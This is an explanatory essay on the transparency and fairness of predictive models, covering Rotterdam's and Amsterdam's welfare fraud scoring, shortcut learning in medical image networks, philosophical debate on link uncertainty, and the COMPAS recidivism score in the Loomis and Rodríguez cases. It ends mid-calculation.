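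Seeing the weights also made a serious mistake harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights lowered that price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and much lower prices, gave the same result. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference between the two groups' adjustments to the model's price.

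Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from noticing unusual apartments. In a third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

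The participants were members of the public guessing apartment prices, and an experienced fraud investigator might do better. But the third experiment suggests that investigators should form their own view of a case before they see the model's score. Rotterdam planned something similar for a successor to its model. Under the plan in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the official who investigates a resident does not know whether the model or a random draw selected that person. This keeps the score from influencing the official's judgement, but it also prevents the official from telling the resident why the city called them in.

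### Amsterdam's model with 15 features

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's problems with a much smaller model. Its Smart Check system, which the city began designing in 2019, scored new welfare applications to decide which to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check was an additive model of the kind Caruana's team had used for pneumonia, with 15 features, including the applicant's total assets and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

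The model's form made it possible to see how much each feature added to an applicant's score. The city gave several versions of the model to reporters, who looked at how it would assess an imaginary applicant. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator. The result did not depend on how other people scored, as it did in Rotterdam.

The curves could not show whether the model was fair to different nationalities, because nationality was not a feature. To find out, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

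| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The measures can disagree because the two groups had different shares of applications that needed investigation. The figures imply about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones. These shares are uncertain because the labels, as the city admitted, involved subjective judgement.

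Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. But a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for, widened.

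From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men, reversing the first version's biases. The model also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

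Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but finds the new bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since each group had so few applications. Reading the 15 curves did not reveal the cause, because the errors also depended on who applied and which applications actually had problems.

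The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. Its analysis had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

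### What a city owes the people it scores

Lazar argues that those who govern owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the people their decisions affect. Governing here means settling, implementing and enforcing an institution's norms, as a welfare office does when it decides whom to investigate. Even well-intentioned power is legitimate only if it meets what Lazar calls a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the people in power have the proper authority and use it legitimately.

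Rotterdam did not meet this requirement. *Gekleurde technologie*, published by the city's audit office in April 2021, found that residents could not clearly see what role the algorithm played in their being called in, and that no one could trace the city's choices on ethical questions. The number of trees in the model had little to do with these failures, because the city could still have told people that a model had selected them, which data it used and how often its selections turned out to be wrong.

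Amsterdam came closer by entering Smart Check in a public register and consulting a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. In March 2022, the council called for an end to the project, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city carried on. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one complained that the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote. The obstacle for the advocates was their lack of power to stop the plan rather than its complexity, since they understood it well enough to object.

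Selbst and Barocas doubt that being able to read a model is enough to judge it. People judge rules by intuition, which works when a rule is obviously good or bad. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody would have imagined, and people cannot tell by intuition whether those are reasonable. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

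The Rotterdam case supports this view. Inspecting the model's 500 trees would not reveal that the training data contained only 52 people under 27, or that many cases had come from tips. It also would not reveal that the city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged certain groups too often. The city confirmed that it had not used this script. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that the city could have identified the biases before it used the model by examining the categories in the data and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) promises in a governance framework to publish the rules and guidance for its algorithms, but that is not the same as publishing each model's history.

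Amsterdam's records show which measure of fairness the city chose and why, so a critic can dispute that choice. They also show that the city never checked whether its model treated parents differently. But careful work and good records did not make the model fair in practice. Selbst and Barocas claim only that documentation can sometimes justify a model, and Amsterdam's records supported the case against using the city's model.

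Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that calling a system inscrutable lets its owners off too lightly. Whoever puts a system into use has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can ask for the reasons and test them. Kroll calls using a system that is inadequate for its purpose "malpractice". For example, Kroll says reviewers should reject a credit model that relies on the quality of a borrower's clothes, however well clothes predict income, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. The features in Rotterdam's model similarly included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance.

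The city could also test the model's accuracy without understanding how it worked. Its evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that find something wrong, the model would raise that share from about 21 to 32 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove. The Municipality of Rotterdam lists it as out of use since early 2022. The reporters' investigation appeared a year after that date, although Pulitzer Center and van Schie and colleagues both credit it with ending the system. The city had rejected the model because of its results, as Kroll would recommend, but only after using it for about four years.

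Amsterdam's case is harder to reconcile with Kroll's view that inscrutability is a choice made by a system's owners. The city chose a readable model, tested it and compared it with its own staff. It learned enough to stop, but still could not say why the bias had reversed. Kroll accepts that understanding a system may require more experiments or new data, but in a welfare office those experiments involve investigating real people.

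Kroll's approach is also less useful to an individual resident. He rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity, partly because it ignores effects on whole groups. But a resident whose file wrongly records 500 days of money problems needs to know that this entry affected their risk score, and testing the model's average performance won't reveal that.

By January 2023, Rotterdam was selecting people at random while it prepared a new model. It planned to train that model only on the results of random checks and to use "glass box" methods, which would make individual scores easier to explain. Even so, the city's assessment rated the planned model as hard to explain both fully and briefly to the average resident. The city can explain a random selection in one sentence. But if the old model's advantage over random selection was as large as the city's evaluation suggests,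 about 790 of every 1,000 people investigated at random have done nothing wrong, compared with about 685 under the old model.

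## Medical image models that rely on unexpected cues

Rotterdam's model gave some of its highest scores to mothers whose relationship had lasted two years, and nobody could say why the two years mattered. Such a correlation may be an accident of the sample, a real pattern that nobody can explain yet, or the result of confounding, in which another factor, such as how the city chose its cases, is related to both the feature and the outcome. These explanations are hard to tell apart in welfare records but somewhat easier in medical images, because researchers can try a model at another hospital, or change part of an image and run the model again.

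### Correlations that arise by chance

Suppose a hospital has records on n patients, with p features that have nothing to do with the disease it wants to predict. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the true correlation here is zero for every feature. In a sample, though, each one will typically miss zero by about 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 patients. The chance that a given feature misses by more than t is roughly e^(−nt²/2), so the expected number of features beyond t is p times that. The largest correlation lies near the value of t at which this number falls to one, which gives

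largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln(p) / n)

| Patients | 100 features | 10,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The approximation assumes that the features are independent of each other. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) proves that, if they also follow a bell curve, the largest chance correlation behaves the same way whatever the distribution of the outcome.

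Lazar is therefore right that having many features produces strange correlations by chance, but the effect is weak. Multiplying the number of features by 100 raises the largest chance correlation only from 0.30 to 0.43, while quadrupling the number of patients halves it. For Rotterdam's 315 features and 12,700 cases, the formula gives 0.03, so chance is a poor explanation for strong patterns across the whole dataset. But for the 52 recipients under 27, it gives 0.47.

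Models also combine features, which makes chance correlations stronger. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulated 60 cases with 800 unrelated variables and looked for those that best matched the first. The formula puts the strongest correlation with any single variable at about 0.47, and the best combination of four variables matched much more closely. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), neural networks can find patterns even in large datasets of purely random numbers.

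Most such findings disappear in fresh data. Suppose an analyst checks 10,000 irrelevant features in 100 patients and picks the one most correlated with the disease, at 0.43. In another 100 patients from the same hospital, that feature's correlation will probably lie between −0.2 and 0.2, because it ranked first by chance.

A confounded correlation passes the same test. If a hospital uses its portable scanner mainly for the sickest patients, images from that scanner will be correlated with disease among the new patients too. The correlation really is positive in that hospital, but it may be zero or negative in one that uses its scanners differently.

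### Pneumonia models that identified the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They had 158,323 images in total. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

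A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai ranked new patients from those two institutions with an AUC of 0.931, where guessing would score 0.5. On patients from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. Memorising the training images can't explain the higher figure, because all the test patients were new.

The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score was higher than either because roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, scored 0.861.

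To test whether the networks relied on this difference, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
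| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common in the training images from each hospital, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. As the rates grew more uneven, it did better at those hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but performance there fell whichever training hospital had the higher rate, which is hard to attribute to chance.

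Another network could identify the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, often in a style particular to the hospital. Covering the token would not have hidden the source. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

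High dimensionality matters more here than for chance findings. In a table of patient records, an analyst can see and delete the column that names the hospital, but in an X-ray, information about the hospital may be present in most of the image.

The problem can also occur when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent).

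However, networks trained on images from the NIH alone or Mount Sinai alone did not do significantly worse in Indiana than on new patients from the institution where they were trained. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates came from labelling, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

### COVID-19 models and the markings on the film

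Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models on images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 COVID-19 images, which others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and the NIH's 112,120 older images.

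Their networks did well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer problems because both groups came from the same region. Those networks also did much worse on images from the other dataset.

To find out which cues mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between an image of a COVID-19 patient and an image of somebody without the disease. The swap raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the person without the disease, making the odds about a million times higher, and lowered them by 5.63 for the patient. When the researchers instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, at most four had as large an effect. These figures come from a single pair of images and may not be typical. In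 another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted odds.

The researchers also tested whether simpler models would avoid such shortcuts. Neither a smaller network nor a logistic regression held up better at new hospitals. This is fairly direct evidence that the model's complexity was not the cause, though not conclusive, because the logistic regression used 1,024 features that a deep network had extracted from the images, so only the last step was simple.

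The choice of data seems to matter more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searched four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between images of infected and uninfected patients. It found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, and neither in the three collections that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

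Testing a model at a new hospital is better than testing it on fresh data from the old one, but some confounders exist everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues note that networks can identify a patient's sex from X-rays at any hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that relies on the patient's sex will pass the test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube may do well on old images from every hospital but miss a newly arrived patient who has no tube yet. The pattern it learned is real but comes from the treatment, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia records.

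### Beer, refried beans and knees

In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, neither of which a knee could reveal. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of arthritis. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls it moderate for beans. The researchers did not think the result was "mere chance", according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

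One likely explanation is that the network detected which clinical centre took the X-ray. Using the same collection, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that a network could identify the centre with over 95 per cent accuracy. Patients also differed between centres. If people near one centre eat more refried beans, a network that can identify the centre can predict patients' diet better than chance.

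Attempts to remove such cues were only marginally successful. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another that it had not previously used. A network could predict, among other things, the year an X-ray was taken.

When a model predicts what people drink from images of their knees, the result is so implausible that people look for a confounder. If the researchers had trained the model to predict who would need surgery in five years, the same shortcut could have been mistaken for a medical discovery.

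### X-rays that reveal a patient's recorded race

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three chest X-ray collections with more than 200,000 images each. The AUCs for Black patients were between 0.94 and 0.99 on new images from the same collection, and 0.96 or higher when a network trained on one collection was tested on another. Networks also did well on CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

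Race is a social category, and the researchers treated it as one, so they looked for something physical or technical that might go along with it. These were some of their tests on chest X-rays:

| What the model used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Images with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
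| Images of patients with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| Images, after training with diseases equally distributed | 0.75 |

They also cut the images up, and in most cases the networks performed almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. They filtered out everything except fine detail, until the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were looking at an X-ray, and the networks still performed well. Blurring the images reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72. Limiting the data to a single hospital or type of equipment made little difference, which is evidence against the networks using the kind of shortcut that Zech and colleagues found.

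Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the cue. In their abstract, they also rule out proxies, which are features that carry information about race indirectly, but their tests don't fully support that. The drop to 0.75 suggests that differences in disease may play some part, and clipping the brightest pixels may not remove all the bone. The researchers also acknowledge that many small differences together could be partly responsible.

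*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't transfer well, and experiments suggested that these predictions relied on other traits that differed between racial groups in the data. This doesn't refute the earlier finding about X-rays, because ultrasound videos may contain different information, but it shows that networks can't identify race from every kind of medical image.

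Some unexplained patterns are medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predict blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. Another network predicts how much pain patients feel from X-rays of their knees, and could help explain why pain differs between racial groups. It would be hard to distinguish that network by accuracy alone from one that predicts whether patients eat refried beans.

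### Newer ways of looking for the cue

Recent work has mostly tried to detect shortcuts before a hospital uses a model. *Mask of Truth* (2025) hid different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. The results were strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays, but the performance figures did not reveal any for glaucoma, an eye disease. According to the study, a map of the pixels that mattered most to a network may highlight the right part of the eye even if the network uses the wrong property of that part.

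*RoentMod* (2026) adds signs of one disease to X-rays from patients with no findings, then tests whether a model's predictions for other diseases change. In existing models, the predicted probability of those other diseases often rose as well. A doctor who relied on such a model could treat a patient for a disease the image doesn't show.

Hospitals increasingly build their tools on large models that others have trained, and *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in one of these models can spread to every tool built on it. Its list of known cases includes a dataset in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip fractures.

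### Is the obstacle the model or the evidence?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world through a model is link uncertainty, not complexity. She uses the term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about.

She starts with a very simple model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. Anyone can follow the rule, and it makes no difference whether a person or a computer moves the coins. But the model couldn't explain segregation in real cities until researchers had evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they move.

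Sullivan then compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to cancer, so she thinks the network can add to their understanding. The other predicted from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when it had five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation and face shape. But the network also picked up on grooming and posing habits, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

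The chest X-ray experiments support her in one respect. The five networks in the table of pneumonia rates had the same design and were equally hard to interpret, but only one transferred to Indiana because of differences in the data.

They also expose a weakness in the skin cancer example. Doctors have long known that pneumonia is visible on X-rays, as cancer is on skin, but the networks still used the hospital as a cue. Good evidence that an image contains the relevant signs doesn't establish that a given model relies on them, and finding that out requires some knowledge of how the model works. Sullivan accepts that people need to know the broad features a model relies on, and thinks they can usually learn enough from methods such as maps of the important pixels. The glaucoma result in *Mask of Truth* suggests that these maps can fail when a shortcut is well hidden. Opacity then makes the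 link uncertainty harder to remove, even though it isn't the source of it.

*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) raises a different objection, that machine-learning models already have a link to the world because they learn from data about it. People don't know the causes behind the correlations, a problem Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. This term fits the race predictions better than Sullivan's, since the correlation holds across several hospitals and only the reason for it is unknown. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) explains that more accuracy wouldn't reveal the reason, because with many features, incompatible mechanisms can produce nearly the same relationships in the data. A model may therefore predict well whichever mechanism is true.

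Michael Tamir and Elay Shech argue that people shouldn't expect such models to identify causes at all, because the models are only about relationships within the data. Sullivan replies in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022) that scientists use those relationships to understand something else, and that a model can suggest causes for further research to test. She grants that a real correlation may still fail to capture what scientists want to understand, and cites the asthma rule as an example.

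### When a correlation is good enough to act on

A hospital can reasonably use a correlation that nobody understands if mistakes are easy to catch. If a network predicts high blood pressure from a retinal photograph, a nurse can check with a cuff in a minute. A mistake that sends a pneumonia patient home is harder to catch and more dangerous. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that greater risk calls for both stronger outside evidence for the model and more openness about its inferences. This concedes something to her critics, since it makes opacity a bigger problem as the stakes rise.

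Testing a chest X-ray model from the outside doesn't require anyone to explain the network's millions of parameters. The evidence would have to include results from hospitals that supplied no training data, with separate figures for each scanner and department. The hospital should also test the model on patients who haven't yet been treated, because otherwise the model may be detecting chest tubes rather than the condition they treat.

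If a patient sues because a hospital relied on a network that missed their pneumonia, the hospital might cite the network's AUC of 0.931. To decide whether that score justified relying on the network, a court should ask where the test patients came from, since the same network scored 0.815 in Indiana. An expert could also replace the marker on the patient's X-ray and rerun the network. A large change in the output would be good evidence that the marker affected the result, but no change would prove much less, because the same information may be present throughout the image.

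A claim of racial discrimination would be harder to settle. The hospital couldn't rule out discrimination by showing that the network never received the patient's race, since the X-ray may reveal it. The patient would need more evidence than that, because a network that could learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race when it looks for disease. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones, but they did not find new disparities themselves. To check its own model for racial disparities, a hospital has to compare error rates between groups, so it needs records of its patients' race.

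## COMPAS, a secret score matched by simple rules

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Judges, parole boards and prison staff in the United States use it. Equivant, the company that sells it (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret. Many defendants are therefore scored by a model they cannot test the way a hospital can test a network it trained itself, by rerunning it on altered images as often as it likes.

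*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes the main version of COMPAS. Defendants face 137 questions after their arrest, including whether their parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. One model then rates the risk of any new crime, and another the risk of a violent one. Each returns a number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The numbers are deciles, so an 8 means the person's raw score was higher than about 70 per cent of those in a comparison group, not that a new crime is 80 per cent likely. Courts and prisons had used COMPAS on more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

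### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

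Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments.

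On secrecy, the court pointed out that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as twelve earlier arrests, and he could have disputed any answer or offered other evidence against the score. After sentencing, the judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

The court did restrict the score. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

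- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk
- the comparison group is national, nobody has yet checked the scores on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant rechecking
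- the designers meant COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

A judge who reads this list learns that the weights are hidden but still can't tell whether to trust a particular score of 8.

Because COMPAS was secret, the court never found out even how it used sex. Loomis thought that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state thought that it scored men and women alike and then compared each person with others of the same sex, in which case a man and a woman with identical answers would get the same raw score but might fall into different deciles. The court held that, either way, using sex made the scores more accurate.

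Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. But the majority had refused to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool, so secrecy was only part of the reason the court didn't understand it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

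### An answer that moved a score from 8 to 1

The Wisconsin court assumed that checking the inputs gives a person a fair chance to challenge the score. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong input and still had trouble challenging his score. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he had written to, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years, since he was sixteen, and had no disciplinary infractions in the last ten. In July 2016 the board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. His evaluator had ticked "yes" for question 19 on the form, which is about whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

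Rodríguez could see the mistake but couldn't tell whether it mattered, because he did not know the weight of question 19. So he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man had the same answers as Rodríguez except on that question. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 when a reassessment changed his answer to the question from "yes" to "no" and left everything else the same.

This is the test that reporters ran on Rotterdam's welfare model, done by hand with a sample of one:

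f(same file, question 19 = yes) − f(same file, question 19 = no) = 8 − 1 = 7

It is strong evidence that question 19 can matter a great deal. But if the question interacts with other answers, its effect on Rodríguez's own score could have been smaller or larger. Only someone with the formula, or permission to rerun it, could tell him how much his score was affected.

A prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody produced a new score. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the old score and was released, so it is hard to know how much it had contributed to the first refusal. In a shorter account, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), Wexler leaves out the comparisons and writes that he could not explain the error's effect. In both accounts, the score stayed wrong. Publishing the weights would have saved him the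 work of inferring the error's effect, but it would not have made the prison correct his file.

Being able to trace an input also doesn't help prisoners who can't change it. ProPublica reported in April 2025 that TIGER, a risk tool used for parole in Louisiana, doesn't count prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves and focuses on facts about them that can't change.

### Would the formula be readable?

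A court can end secrecy with an order. In commercial lawsuits, judges often make companies show trade secrets to the other side under a protective order, which punishes anyone who leaks them. Wexler argues that criminal courts should do the same, and gives examples from DNA analysis. The maker of one program, STRmix, lets defendants inspect its source code on those terms. When a federal judge made New York City's medical examiner hand over another program, experts promptly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors. (European courts weigh trade secrets against a right to an explanation, as later litigation over credit scores shows.)

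Whether such an order would make COMPAS understandable depends on how simple its formula is. *Psychological AI* points out that outsiders do not know whether it is linear, but there are signs that it is fairly simple. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, writes that experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training it, and that its documentation describes a model people could read. The score also uses fewer answers than the 137 questions suggest. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, note that COMPAS collects many facts that can change over time, such as employment or drug use, but that relatively few of them count towards the risk score.

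Rudin and two colleagues tried to recover part of the formula from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which reporters at ProPublica had obtained and published in 2016. Suppose the raw score has the form

score = a(age) + r(everything else)

and r can't fall below some minimum. If the data include people with that minimum at every age, the lowest score at each age follows the curve a, shifted by a constant. The documentation describes a straight line. The lowest scores instead formed a bend, falling steeply among young adults and more slowly after that.

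The researchers concluded only that COMPAS *may* depend on age in a nonlinear way, because they lacked many of the inputs and some other factor that varies with age could have produced the curve. Even that possibility casts doubt on ProPublica's well-known finding that Black defendants got higher scores than white ones with similar records. That finding came from a regression that assumed a linear effect of age. If the true effect is curved, the regression leaves part of it unexplained and could wrongly attribute that part to race, because the Black defendants were younger on average. COMPAS may still be biased, but critics of a secret model can go wrong because they have to guess how it uses its inputs.

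The Wisconsin court may also have been misinformed. It concluded from Northpointe's guide that the scores depend largely on criminal history, but Rudin reports that they do not seem to depend heavily on it, judging by the reconstruction. The court could have checked this quickly if it had had the formula.

### Two features against 137

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used the Broward County records to test how much all the questions add. They found that a linear model with two features, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS. The two-feature model was correct for about 66.8 per cent of defendants and COMPAS for about 65.4 per cent. A linear model with seven features scored 66.6 per cent, so the other five added nothing by this measure. A more flexible, nonlinear method did no better, at 65.2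 per cent.

None of these figures is high. In the sample of 1,000 defendants that Dressel and Farid also asked volunteers to assess, 48 per cent were arrested again within two years, so predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right 52 per cent of the time.

The 400 volunteers, recruited online, were right about 62 per cent of the time, and this result attracted most of the criticism. Holsinger and colleagues objected that the task was easy because the volunteers saw only a few relevant facts, learned after each answer whether they were right, and could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy. These objections to the comparison with people are fair, but they don't apply to the two-feature model.

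Angelino and colleagues got a similar result with no arithmetic at all. Their program, CORELS, produced this list from the same records, as Rudin reproduces it:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
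4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a new rule must correct the prediction for at least one more person in every hundred to earn its place. The program discards whole families of lists once it can show that none of them could beat the best one so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no better list exists among those it was allowed to build. According to Rudin, the list above and COMPAS make both kinds of error, false alarms and misses, at similar rates in Broward County.

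So the county did not need a secret formula to get this level of accuracy. But the list doesn't explain COMPAS, because two predictors can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. With yes/no predictions, they disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about 35 per cent of people, then

disagreement = 0.35 + 0.35 − 2 × (share that both get wrong)

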